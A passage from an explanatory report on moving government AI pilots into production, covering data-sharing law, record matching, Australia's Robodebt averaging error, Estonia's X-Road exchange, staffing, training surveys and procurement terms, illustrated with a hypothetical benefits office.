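The office can negotiate a separate agreement with each data owner, or the government can pass a general law on sharing. Agreements are quicker when a service needs only two or three sources. A law takes longer, but later projects then don't have to negotiate their own agreements. Ireland passed a Data Sharing and Governance Act in 2019. Estonia has a "once-only" rule, which bars agencies from asking citizens for data that another agency already holds. National Capability Benchmark's *X-Road national data exchange layer*, an entry on a website that records what states have delivered, describes this law as the part that makes the Estonian system work and the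 hardest part to pass.

Advice from the regulator can shorten the process. In 2023, France's data protection authority chose four public-service AI projects, including a job-search tool at the national employment agency, and helped their teams work out how to comply, without waiving any legal requirements.

By the end of this step, the project lead should be able to name the provision that permits each exchange. If nobody can, or if staff are emailing each other extracts because approval is taking too long, the service is not ready for production.

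### Match the records

The agent next has to find the same person in all four sources. This is easiest where everyone has a single official number, as every resident of Estonia does. *Introduction of X-tee* (Veldre, 2016), a guide from the Estonian state's information system authority, describes such numbers as the only correct way to tell one Mr Smith from another.

Where the law or the old records rule out a shared number, the office has to compare names, birth dates and addresses and decide how closely they must match. A loose standard assigns some people's earnings to strangers, while a strict one leaves more people without a match. When a decision could cut a payment, it is safer to use a strict standard and send doubtful cases to a clerk. Changes of address are especially difficult because the address is one of the details used for matching.

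Small gaps in matching also add up. Suppose each of the three outside sources has a reliable match for 95% of claimants, and the gaps are unrelated. All three will match for 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 of claimants, or about 86%, so clerks must still handle about one case in seven. A pilot that used one source would have left only one in twenty unmatched. The office should measure the match rate across all the sources together, and check whether it is worse for people with common names or people who move often.

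### Agree what the data mean

Two departments can hold accurate records about the same person and still mean different things by "income". A tax authority may need the total for the year, while a benefits office may need the amount for each fortnight. Governments can adopt one definition or let each department keep its own and convert between them. A common definition makes sharing simpler, but tax and benefit laws often differ for good reasons. Conversion keeps those differences, provided the data are detailed enough.

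Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated some debts by averaging, which meant spreading a person's income for the year evenly over 26 fortnights. The scheme was designed to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's financial regulator. It started as a pilot in early 2015. Services Australia, which now runs the payments, acknowledges that averaging was used for some debts when a person's reported income differed from the tax office's figures and nobody had explained why.

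This example uses invented amounts and a simplified benefit rule. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, truthfully reports no earnings and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the second half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
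|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit received | None claimed | A$600 |
| Earnings after averaging (A$26,000 ÷ 26) | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not applicable | A$175 |
| False overpayment | None | A$425 |

The benefit due on averaged earnings is 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150), or A$175 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a false overpayment of A$5,525, although she was entitled to all the money she received.

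The error in this example comes from treating an annual total as if it showed when the woman earned the money. The tax office has the right total for the year, and she reported the right amount for each fortnight, so a quality check on either set of records would have found nothing wrong.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight, so a pilot that happened to include mostly steady earners could have looked successful. But many people on benefits have uneven earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that assuming steady earnings works especially poorly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't line up. He warned about the method in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging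 key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

Australia had also removed the step most likely to catch the error. Compliance officers used to talk to recipients, examine the file and, if necessary, get information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, the agency could act on tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. Recipients had to disprove the figure or face a debt and possibly a 10% penalty, according to the inquiry's report, as reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. In the example, the penalty would add A$552.50.

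The Robodebt scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based even partly on averaging, according to the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

Robodebt was rule-based automation, not machine learning, and applied fixed arithmetic that a clerk could have done by hand. A more sophisticated system would not have solved the problem, because many patterns of work add up to A$26,000 and the annual total does not show which one occurred. The remedy is to obtain earnings for each fortnight from payslips or employers before deciding anything. The written definition of any shared field should state the period it covers, and the office should worry if people who challenge its decisions are often right.

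### Test the quality

Cleaning a copy of the data is quickest for a pilot. In production, the same errors return with the next day's records, so someone has to correct them at the source. This is slower and may require another department to do tedious work for a service it does not run. RAND found that data cleaning has low prestige in organisations, which makes it easy to neglect.

Before launch, the benefits office could pick 400 recent changes of address at random and compare the address the agent would have used with the one in the original documents. If 20 of the 400 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, give or take about 2 percentage points. An office that processes 1,000 changes a week should expect between 30 and 70 errors a week. It can then decide whether its clerks could find and correct that many.

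The office should repeat the test after launch, because other departments change their forms and software. A live error rate well above the pilot's suggests that the trial data were unusually clean. It is also a bad sign if clerks start keeping their own corrected lists.

### Connect the systems

There are three common ways to connect departments' systems:

| Option | When it makes sense | Main drawback | Sign of failure |
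|---|---|---|---|
| Central store that holds copies of everyone's data | Analysts need many records at once, for example to train a model | One break-in exposes everything, and copies go out of date | The store and the original records disagree |
| Direct links between pairs of systems | Only two or three systems need to share | Links multiply, and each has its own design | One upgrade breaks several services |
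| Exchange through which departments query each other | Many bodies need current facts about one person at a time | Every member has to follow common rules | Departments have connected but rarely send a query |

The number of direct links grows quickly as more departments share data. Ten departments would need 45 links to share directly with one another, since each connects to nine others and each link serves two departments. With an exchange, they would need only ten connections, one for each department.

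Estonia has run a data exchange called X-Road (X-tee in Estonian) since 2001. Each agency keeps its own database, and the state tries to hold only one original of each fact, so that two copies cannot contradict each other. The designers avoided a central database partly because of a scandal in 1996, when Estonian television reported that a hacker had built an illegal database combining home addresses, the prime minister's financial obligations and other private data.

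Veldre explains the system with a stray pet. A town finds an animal with a microchip and wants to return it:

1. The town's computer sends the chip number to the town's own security server, which encrypts the request and sends it over the internet.
2. The pet register's security server receives it and passes it to an adapter, a program that translates the request into a form the register's database can use.
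3. The adapter checks that the town has permission, and the answer returns by the same route with the owner's identity.
4. A request to the population register then finds the owner's contact details.

Before any of this, the town must join X-Road and sign an agreement with each register. For the population register, it must also show that it needs personal data for a public task. The security servers log every request so that later tampering with the log can be detected. Members can send only predefined types of request, so the town can look up one chip number but cannot request a list of all the black cats on a street.

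That restriction would suit the benefits office's agent, which deals with one claimant at a time and should not be able to browse the whole population's records. But it would make it hard to gather thousands of past cases for training a model, so the office would probably need a separate extract with its own legal approval.

Estonian organisations use the exchange heavily. In July 2026 it carried 374.9 million queries between 1,000 organisations, 251 of them government bodies, according to official figures quoted by National Capability Benchmark. Queries between public bodies made up 67% of the traffic from December 2025 to May 2026, according to *X-Road Insights*, an analysis of the public logs by the software company Nortal. The OECD's *Digital governments at a turning point* (2026) describes how governments elsewhere have often built shared systems that their departments hardly use.

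Estonia's X-Road software is free, and Finland and Iceland also run it, but the conditions in Estonia are harder to copy. The country has a small administration, a national identity system and a law that binds every agency, and it has had 25 years to build up use. Query counts measure how much data moves, not whether decisions improve. Piret Hirv of Estonia's e-Governance Academy reports in *The learning curve for effective AI in government* (Plantera) that the country's government uses nearly 200 AI-based solutions. She warns that an agency that has not sorted out how it delivers a service ends up with "a messy process, smoothly covered with AI".

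### Name an owner

During a pilot, the project team can sort out data problems by talking to colleagues in person. Once the team has moved on, someone else has to deal with the problem when the housing department changes the format of its rent field and the agent starts misreading it.

The department that collects the data is best placed to correct it, but the team running the AI service is likely to notice errors first. A central data office can settle disputes between the two, though it may know little about either's work. A sensible arrangement would have the collecting department own each dataset, one named manager answer for the service's results, and the central office step in only when they disagree. X-Road is similar in that each data owner sets the conditions for access, while the centre admits members and monitors traffic without handling the data.

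Separate budgets can undermine this arrangement. Dean Grandy of KPMG argues that governments struggle to scale technology when they allocate responsibility, priorities and funding within silos. The housing department, for instance, may have no budget for correcting rent figures that only the benefits office uses. If departments pass error reports back and forth and the record stays wrong, the service has no effective owner.

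### Decide what to do with the old systems

Old systems make many of these steps harder, and maintenance uses money that could pay for replacing them. KPMG found that 40% of respondents would spend more than 40% of their technology budgets on maintenance. *Governments Eye AI at Scale but Face Major Execution Barriers* (2026), New Kerala's version of an ANI agency story, changes this to 40% of all such budgets. It also describes the money as going to legacy systems, although new systems need maintenance too.

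The KPMG figure alone is not enough to calculate the average share of budgets spent on maintenance. If 40% of organisations spend between 40% and 100% of their budgets on it and the rest spend up to 40%, the average could be anywhere from 16% to 64%.

In 2025 the UK government estimated that 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated, rising to 70% in some organisations. It also found that legacy systems often cost three to four times as much to maintain as modern ones. The OECD, which reports these estimates, notes that most other governments have not done the analysis needed to make their own.

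Together, the two British estimates suggest how much of a maintenance budget outdated systems can take up. If all systems were the same size and each outdated one cost three times as much to maintain as a newer one, the outdated 28% would take up 54% of the budget. At four times the cost, they would take up 61%. Real systems vary greatly in size, so these figures are only a rough guide.

An organisation has several ways to deal with a legacy system:

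| Option | When it makes sense | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it and add an adapter | It works reliably but is hard to connect | Staff still retype results, or updates arrive too late |
| Rewrite its code in a modern language | Its rules are sound but few people can maintain the code | Nobody can explain what parts of the old code do |
| Replace it | The supplier has ended support, or the system cannot do the new job | The old and new systems calculate different payments |
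| Retire it | Another system already does the same work | Staff keep returning to it for unusual cases |

An adapter is probably the best start for the benefits office's 1990s claims database. X-Road's adapters work with whatever database an agency already has, so connecting a system does not always mean replacing it. The office would still pay to maintain the database. If the database updates only overnight, the agent would be working with yesterday's claims. That may be acceptable for sorting letters but not for changing a payment on the day it is due.

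AI may make rewriting old systems cheaper, and the US Department of Defense has already used it to modernise code. The new code still has to produce the same results as the old, including for rare cases that nobody has documented.

Replacing an old system can go badly wrong. Canada introduced a new pay system for federal employees, Phoenix, in 2016. National Capability Benchmark reports that by April 2022 the government had spent more than C$2.6 billion supporting and stabilising it and correcting pay errors. A benefits office can reduce this risk by running the old and new systems side by side for several payment cycles and investigating every difference before switching the old one off.

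Those checks take time, so KPMG's forecast is more plausible for some organisations than for others. An organisation that needed only an adapter and already had its data agreements in place could have connected an AI tool within 12 months, but one that had to replace its main database first would have struggled to finish in that time, let alone show returns from several AI tools that depended on it.

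## Finding and training the staff

An AI roll-out needs three groups of staff, which differ greatly in size and in what they need to know. Suppose the benefits office has 3,000 clerks in its sixty branches. It might need ten people to build and run the letter-sorting tool and another five to buy and oversee it.

| Group | Work in the benefits office | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Builders and operators | Connect the tool to the claims database, watch for faults, adjust it when a form changes | Software, data, testing and security |
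| Buyers and overseers | Write the contract, decide what the tool may do, check the supplier's results | Enough technology to question a supplier, plus the law and the service itself |
| Users | Work from the sorted post every day and correct mistakes | What the tool does badly, what data they may enter, when to overrule it |

A shortage in any one group can hold up the whole roll-out. The office needs builders to connect the tool to the old database, and overseers to check the supplier's claim that it works. Clerks who distrust the tool may sort the trays again by hand, which cancels the saving. All these problems can go unnoticed in a pilot, because the supplier may do the technical work and the team testing the tool may have volunteered.

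### KPMG's figures on skills

Respondents to the government edition ranked skills and talent as the top factor in successfully delivering their technology strategy. KPMG gives the rank without percentages, so the size of the lead is unknown.

In the same survey, 38% of respondents, or about 44 people, said they had great ideas for digital transformation over the next two years but lacked the talent to carry them out. About 71 did not report this problem, which is more than the 55 who expected to reach the top adoption stage within a year. The forecast could therefore come true even if every organisation short of talent missed the target.

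The 38% may understate the problem, because technology chiefs know how many engineers they lack but may know less about whether clerks in a distant branch can use the tools.

KPMG also found that 86% expected managing AI agents to become an important skill within five years. In the benefits office, this would mean deciding which files an agent may change, checking a sample of its cases and stopping it when something goes wrong. Organisations already working on agents need people with this skill much sooner, and the figure does not show whether they have any.

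More than three-quarters of respondents said their recruitment strategy included AI-specific jobs, such as prompt engineers, who write and test instructions for AI models, and AI ethicists, though a strategy can include jobs that are still vacant. Of the 115 respondents, at least 87 reported such a strategy and about 44 reported a lack of talent, so roughly 16 or more must have reported both.

More than a third of respondents said they hire for a role only if they can confirm that AI can't do the same tasks. This can save money if somebody has tested AI on the actual work. But a benefits office that stops replacing clerks after a good pilot will be short of staff if the full roll-out is late. It will also have fewer people who have sorted post themselves, and they are probably the best at noticing a misfiled letter.

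### Whether the shortage has eased

In KPMG's 2024 survey, 66% of government respondents said they had great ideas but no access to the talent they needed. The equivalent figure is now 38%, a fall of 28 percentage points that the government edition does not mention.

Chance does not explain a fall of that size. The standard error of a difference combines the errors of both samples:

standard error = √(0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 118 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 115) ≈ 6.3 percentage points

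Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12 points, less than half the fall.

Differences between the two samples could explain part of the fall in the share of organisations lacking talent. The 2026 survey covered only large bodies, which may find it easier to attract specialists. In 2024, about a quarter of respondents worked for organisations with no more than 1,000 employees. Even if all of those organisations had lacked talent, the share among larger ones would still have been about 55%, so the difference in size cannot explain the whole fall. The mix of countries and types of public body may also have changed.

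The question also measures talent against plans, so an organisation can report a smaller shortage by planning less. Most government respondents are mainly concerned with maintaining and modernising old systems, which may require fewer rare skills than transforming them.

Modest plans might also explain why governments reported less of a talent shortage than organisations in general. In the global edition, KPMG found that 53% of organisations lacked the talent for their plans, 15 points more than among governments. Chance would normally produce a gap of no more than about 9 points. The difference is surprising if technology companies can outbid governments for the same engineers.

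Official sources give less reason to think the shortage is over. In a 2024 survey by the UK's National Audit Office, which examines public spending, 70% of bodies named skills as a barrier to using AI. That survey predates much of the training described below, but the OECD, drawing on work it published in 2025, still calls skills gaps the most common challenge to successful AI adoption in government. This is compatible with KPMG's 38%, because the most common problem need not affect most organisations.

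### What governments teach

Of the 36 OECD countries surveyed, 32 had some training to support AI in government by the end of 2024. Far fewer taught officials to use AI in a particular kind of work.

| Training topic | OECD countries offering it (of 36) |
|---|---|
| Practical use of AI tools | 28 |
| Ethical use | 22 |
| Data privacy and security | 20 |
| Using AI in public services | 13 |
| Using AI in policymaking | 13 |

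Clerks in the benefits office need both general and specific training. A general course can teach them not to paste a claimant's medical details into a public chatbot. They also need to learn that the sorting tool tends to mistake a landlord's letter for a change of address. Only people who know the tool and the incoming post can teach that, so the office would have to write this part of the training itself.

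The OECD counts a country if it offers a course, however few officials take it. Many programmes have also started since the OECD's survey period ended, including the UK's "AI for All", which aims to build confidence and encourage responsible use across the civil service. Brazil has separate courses for five kinds of official, from frontline staff to senior leaders.

Some governments have made training compulsory. Washington, DC requires it for all employees and contractors, according to the DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *DC Becomes First Major U.S. City to Require Responsible AI Training* (2026). The course is free and self-paced. In Rwanda, nearly 200,000 public servants have completed a mandatory course, at least 76% of them frontline workers, according to its provider, Apolitical (2026).

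These programmes are still unusual in the United States. The *Government AI Landscape Assessment* from Code for America, a non-profit that works on government technology, rates how well states are building AI skills and capacity. It puts 14 at the lowest of four levels, 23 at the second, 10 at the third and only four at the top.

### How many public employees use AI

Surveys of public employees differ widely on how many use AI at work. The largest comes from InnovateUS, a non-profit that has trained more than 250,000 American public employees in AI, design and data analysis. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) gives the main results from 106,300 responses collected before its courses and 67,002 collected afterwards. Before their first course, 51% had never used generative AI, and another 14% had tried it only outside work.

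The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, surveyed civil servants in twelve US states. The research company Public First surveyed public servants in ten countries, including Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. Google sponsored that survey, according to ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026). In Scotland, the technology magazine Futurescot put 63 questions to staff of government agencies, councils, health boards and other bodies. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports their answers.

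| Survey | Respondents | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| InnovateUS | People starting a course, June 2024 to May 2026 | 35% had used generative AI at work |
| Hoover Institution | More than 1,000 | 25% used generative AI for work, about 17% at least weekly |
| Public First | 3,335 | 74% used AI |
| Futurescot | 130 | 75% used approved AI tools, 52% at least weekly |

Much of the difference probably comes from who answered and what they were asked. People who sign up for an introductory course are more likely than their colleagues to be beginners. InnovateUS also pools two years of answers, so its 35% includes people who answered in mid-2024 and may have started using AI since. In Scotland, people with strong views may have been more willing to answer the survey's 63 questions, and 130 respondents are too few to represent every kind of public body.

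Like the figures for American businesses, these figures do not show whether AI is in production at scale. They may also miss some production use, because a clerk who handles letters sorted by AI might not think of herself as a user. Use among individuals can be high even when organisations use AI poorly. In the ten-country survey, for example, only 18% of public servants said governments were using AI effectively.

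### Why some staff do not use it

InnovateUS asked people who did not use generative AI for their reasons. According to Blake, 28% said it did not apply to their job, 23% did not know how to use it and 19% were unsure whether they were allowed to.

A course can help staff who do not know how to use AI, and it may help some who think AI is irrelevant to them. The research team found that staff with little experience of AI knew of few uses beyond writing reports and summarising files, according to McCue's *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report* (2026). Staff who are unsure whether they have permission need a clear answer from their employer, such as a one-page list of permitted tools and data.

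The Scottish results suggest that access and rules are not enough either. Twenty of the 130 respondents (15%) had approved tools but chose not to use them. They rated their trust in AI at an average of 1.7 out of 10, compared with 4.5 for all respondents, and 16 of them thought AI was mostly hype or that its risks outweighed its benefits. If the same share of the benefits office's clerks refused, 450 people would not be using the new tool.

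O'Sullivan reports that 21% of the Scottish staff used personal, unapproved AI tools for work at least occasionally. Even among those who called their organisation's rules clear and well communicated, almost one in five did so. A council manager said ChatGPT and Claude were better for some tasks. Of the 98 people who used approved tools, 94 had Microsoft Copilot, and no other product had more than 10 users. An employer in this position may need to approve a better tool as well as explain the rules.

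Encouragement from managers to experiment is one of the best predictors of whether staff use AI, according to Allwork.Space's *Government Workers Are Rapidly Embracing AI* (2026). This is a correlation, and managers may be more willing to encourage AI where it already suits the work. Still, the benefits office would be wise to train branch managers before their clerks, so that someone nearby can answer the clerks' questions in the first week.

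### Whether training changes the work

Nobody has yet shown that these courses improve public services. InnovateUS measured confidence and intended use, and beginners in particular said they could better imagine practical uses after a course. There were 37% fewer responses after training than before. If the people who gained least were also the least likely to answer again, the results overstate the improvement.

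New York State used InnovateUS courses in a pilot for staff from several agencies. GovTech, a trade publication, reports that 87% of participants had no previous training and that overall confidence in using AI rose by 36%. More confidence helps people who are afraid to start, but it can do harm if it also makes people more likely to accept wrong answers.

Pennsylvania trained 175 state employees to use ChatGPT, and they reported saving an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it, according to *From Curiosity to Capability*, a Reboot Democracy article by two researchers about the InnovateUS findings. These are the employees' own estimates, and there was no comparison group that had ChatGPT but no training, so the saving could come entirely from the tool rather than the training.

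Average savings can also hide large differences between workers. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). The 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Savings rose with education, income and seniority. The survey covered workers in general, so the pattern may differ among clerks who all do the same job. Blake cites a Stanford and MIT study of customer-support workers in which less experienced staff tended to gain the most.

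The benefits office could measure the effect of training. It would give the sorting tool to all sixty branches, choose thirty by lot to train first and train the rest two months later. During those two months, it would compare how long clerks in the two groups spend on each letter, how many of the tool's mistakes they catch and how often they sort a tray again by hand. Both groups have the tool, so a clear difference would probably be due to the training. If there is none, the office can revise the training before spending more on it.

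Training can help staff avoid mistakes as well as save time. Reboot Democracy describes a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who had no AI training and used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The worker pasted in confidential details about the family and did not notice that its output understated signs of danger. A short course could have warned against both mistakes, but AI output would still need a proper check before anyone relied on it.

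### Train, hire or contract

An organisation that lacks a skill can teach it to existing staff, recruit someone who has it or pay a contractor.

| Route | Cost | Speed | Main risk | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Courses may be free, but working time is not | Hours for the basics, much longer for engineering | Staff finish the course and work as before | Users and overseers |
| Hire | A salary for as long as the job lasts | Often several months | The post stays vacant, or the recruit leaves for better pay | Overseers and a core of builders |
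| Contract | In the UK, up to three or four times the cost of an employee | Often weeks, if a suitable contract already exists | Knowledge leaves with the contractor | Short technical jobs, such as building an adapter |

Training is the only practical route for the 3,000 clerks, and the main thing it requires is their time. A free half-day course would take 1,500 working days in total, or about seven years of one person's work. Longer courses make sense only for small groups. Colombia offers public servants a free 80-hour diploma in AI, which the OECD lists among the newer programmes. Putting all 3,000 clerks through a course of that length would take about 150 years of working time, while five overseers could each finish it in about two weeks.

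Training can persuade staff to stay, although employers sometimes worry that trained staff will leave for better-paid jobs. KPMG cites an earlier survey of more than 4,000 workers, in which 62% said an organisation's investment in training influenced whether they would join, leave or stay.

Hiring suits work that continues after the launch. Somebody has to maintain the sorting tool for as long as the office uses it, and a clerk can't learn software engineering in a course of a few days. Central funding can help when a single agency cannot afford specialists. France's ALLiaNCE programme gives agencies an average of €100,000 per project to bring in talent, and the agencies pay part of the cost. It supported eight AI products in 2024.

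Contractors are worth their price mainly for short jobs. A contractor costs three to four times as much as an employee, so one who spends three months building an adapter costs as much as an employee does in nine to twelve months. That may be reasonable if the office has no further work of this kind. A contractor who covers a vacancy for a year costs as much as an employee would in three or four years.

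Governments also rely on outside expertise. In 2024, KPMG's government respondents named it as their top way to gain capabilities quickly, and in 2026, 75% planned to expand their technology partnerships. Across all industries, organisations expected permanent human employees to make up 42% of their technology workforce by 2027, down five percentage points from 2025, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK.

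A public body that relies on partners still needs its own overseers to judge their work. KPMG, which sells such partnerships, acknowledges that many respondents are unsure whether they have the in-house expertise to manage them. The OECD warns that buyers need enough technical understanding to define what a system should do and to check whether the supplier delivers it. If the benefits office can afford only one new specialist, an overseer is probably the best choice, because the office can hire a supplier to build the system but should not let that supplier assess its own work.

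KPMG's 12-month forecast makes contractors more attractive. An organisation that only began recruiting engineers when it answered the survey could have spent half the year filling the posts. Contractors would have started sooner, but their fees make it harder to achieve the returns that the top adoption stage requires.

The office can limit its dependence on contractors by pairing each one with an employee from the first day and making the handover part of the contract. Before the final payment, the employee should connect a test branch and repair a deliberate fault without the contractor's help. If the employee can't do both, the office is not ready to run the tool alone.

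## Funding, buying and measuring returns

Once the benefits office has its data links and trained staff, it still has to pay for AI in all sixty branches. A pilot often costs little enough to come out of an existing budget, but a full roll-out usually needs separate approval. Whoever approves it will want to know what the pilot saved and how the office will measure the return on the larger sum.

### KPMG's figures on spending and value

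In the government edition, KPMG reports that 36% of respondents, or about 41 people, said their organisation would spend more than US$100 million on digital technologies this year. The chart gives organisations' "typical annual investment", so the 36% may describe a normal year rather than a planned increase. The figure covers all digital technology and does not show how much is spent on AI.

KPMG also found that 55% of respondents, or about 63 people, get at least 40% of the financial value of their digital technology from "foundational and core" systems. These include cloud computing and the software that manages finances and customer records, but not AI, which is a separate category. The 55% does not show that core systems are the better investment, because KPMG does not publish how much respondents spend on each category. For example, an organisation that spends 70% of its technology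 budget on core systems and gets 40% of its value from them would be earning a lower return on them than on its other technology.

About 86 government respondents (75%) plan to expand their technology partnerships. The figure across all industries is 90%, according to the KPMG global edition, so governments are less keen than others. Asked what limits collaboration on emerging technologies, 12% of government respondents chose security concerns and another 12% chose concerns about intellectual property and data protection. Another 11% chose geopolitical tensions and 10% chose misaligned incentives. Shares across the twelve options range from 4% to 12%, and chance alone could explain that spread, as with KPMG's ranking of data improvements. But the two most popular answers are closely related and together make up almost a quarter of the total, which gives some support to KPMG's conclusion that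 data protection and security are the main obstacle.

### Whether higher spending brings better returns

KPMG reports "a direct correlation between investment levels and financial returns" among governments, but returns did not rise with investment at every level. Organisations that invested less than US$10 million reported the lowest returns. Those that invested between US$50 million and US$100 million reported the highest, ahead of the 41 or so respondents that spend more than US$100 million.

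"Returns" could also mean either total value or value per dollar invested. Suppose a small agency invests US$5 million and gains US$15 million, while a large ministry invests US$75 million and gains US$90 million. The ministry's total gain is six times as large, but it gained US$1.20 for each dollar and the agency gained US$3. KPMG's chart shows total value in dollars, so the ministry would appear well ahead. Large organisations tend to have large totals for both investment and value, and this alone would produce a correlation between the two.

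The survey could not measure the rate of return precisely, because respondents chose from ranges. Someone who picked US$10–25 million for investment and US$25–50 million for value could have got back between one and five times the investment. About 74 respondents reported spending US$100 million or less, and they are divided among several ranges, so each result comes from a few dozen answers at most. Even a reliable correlation would not show whether spending produced the returns or successful programmes attracted funding.

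In the much larger global edition, by contrast, KPMG states that "Higher investment does not guarantee better returns". The average return was twice the investment, but smaller organisations reported 3.6 times. KPMG's "high performers" reported 4.5 times while investing less relative to revenue, but this result is partly circular because organisations needed a return of at least 200% to qualify for that group.

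KPMG says small, focused investments do well at first. Returns then slow as organisations connect more systems, and recover once those organisations have more experience. If this is right, the benefits office should expect a lower rate of return from its first large expansion than from its pilot. That is a better planning assumption than the government edition's advice that "Incremental budgets lead to incremental value", which encourages clients to spend more.

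### Decide what would justify the expansion

The OECD found that 32 of 36 member countries fund the development or use of AI in government, 15 through dedicated funds and 17 through general digital budgets. The sums per project can be modest. One Danish fund spent about €26 million on 40 AI projects, an average of about €650,000. A Turkish programme supports 41 projects with about €4 million over three years, an average of just under €100,000. Grants of this size can pay for a trial and perhaps a first version, but a service used in many branches needs funding every year.

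Before asking for that money, the office should check that it needs AI. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* warns that people often start with a technology and then look for a problem to solve with it. It cites RAND's finding that projects fail because teams misunderstand the problem or use AI unnecessarily. If a third of the office's letters come from claimants who misread one question on a form, rewriting the question would cost less than sorting the letters.

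The office can then release the money in stages and write down the condition for each stage before the pilot begins. It might expand from one branch to ten if the tool saves at least a minute per letter, after counting the time clerks spend correcting its mistakes. It might go from ten to sixty only if branches with poor records see the same saving. The pilot is a real test only if someone can name a result that would stop the roll-out, and it helps to do this early because after months of work almost any result can look good enough to continue.

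### Build or buy

| Route | When it makes sense | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a tool in-house | The job is unusual or the data are sensitive, and the office can keep its own builders | Salaries for as long as the tool runs | The builders leave and nobody can maintain it |
| Buy a general assistant | Many employees write, search and summarise | A licence for each person, whether or not they use it | Small savings spread over many people, which are hard to count |
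| Buy a specialised system | One large, repetitive job has a result that the office can count | Setting it up and connecting it to existing systems | The supplier controls updates, data formats and the price at renewal |

An organisation can combine these routes. The UK's Department for Business and Trade tried Microsoft's general assistant, Copilot, in late 2024. It also built its own tool based on a language model, according to the department's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026).

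A public body can build an AI tool without training a model by writing its own software around an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available for others to run. The OECD notes that this gives governments more control over data, more scope to adapt the model to local languages and procedures, and less dependence on one supplier. Many would have to rent the hardware to run it, since only 13 of 36 OECD governments reported using specialised AI chips, while 26 had suitable cloud capacity.

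Specialised tools have produced some of the largest reported savings. Korea has one that drafts requests for proposals, the documents in which a government tells suppliers what it wants to buy. The OECD reports that it cut preparation time by 70%. The UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* describes a trial of AI coding assistants among more than 1,000 technical staff. They reported saving 56 minutes a day, about twice as much as British officials reported for a general assistant. According to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, the trial's evaluators acknowledged that optimism may have led people to overestimate their savings. Programmers may also have more work that suits AI than other officials do.

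A specialised system suits letter sorting at the benefits office because the work is repetitive and easy to count. Head-office staff who write briefings and sit in meetings would get more from a general assistant. Building in-house makes sense mainly for work that no supplier understands, such as applying the office's own benefit rules.

### Terms to settle before signing

Only 21 of 36 OECD countries give their public bodies central support for buying AI, and none of the candidate countries does. This support can include standard criteria and model contract clauses. Without it, each agency has to negotiate its own terms, often with a supplier that has negotiated many similar contracts. The OECD warns that contracts may then fail to adequately cover data rights, audits, monitoring or what happens when the contract ends.

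Lock-in means leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays even when it would prefer another. Suppose the office would have to spend £200,000 to connect a replacement for its letter-sorting tool. Over a five-year renewal, the current supplier could charge nearly £40,000 a year more than its competitors and still cost less than switching. The office can limit this by agreeing renewal prices at the start and owning the adapter that links the tool to the claims database, so a new supplier can use it.

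A general assistant creates a different kind of dependence, because staff build their habits around it. Australia's Copilot trial had more than 2,000 participants from over 50 agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* include one participant's concern about lock-in as the public service came to rely on the tool.

Data rights cover clerks' corrections as well as the letters. Each time a clerk moves a letter to the right tray, the correction becomes an example a model could learn from. After two years, the office might have 50,000 such examples. The contract should give the office ownership of them and specify whether the supplier may use them to improve products it sells to others. If the supplier keeps them and the office switches to a competitor, the new tool would have none of these examples to learn from.

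Exit terms should require the supplier to hand over the data, corrections and settings in a format that other software can read, keep the old tool running during the changeover, and delete its copies afterwards. They should also fix the price of any help the supplier provides. The office can test the most important of these terms during the pilot by asking for a full export and loading it into another system. If that takes weeks or loses the clerks' corrections, the office should solve the problem before it signs a larger contract, while it still has bargaining power.

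### What government trials found

Three British evaluations tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers twelve organisations. The other two are the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a smaller but stricter experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland.

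| Evaluation | Tool and date | Participants | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Copilot, September–December 2024 | 20,000 licence holders, of whom 7,115 answered a survey | Users' own estimates | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | Copilot, October–December 2024 | 1,000 licence holders, of whom 32% returned a diary | Diaries, interviews and observed tasks | Small savings on most tasks, no evidence of higher productivity |
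| Department for Work and Pensions | Copilot, October 2024–March 2025 | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | Comparison of the two groups' answers | 19 minutes saved a day |
| Central Bank of Ireland | Generative AI, results published February 2025 | 143 staff | Randomised trial with two tasks | Gains depended on the task |

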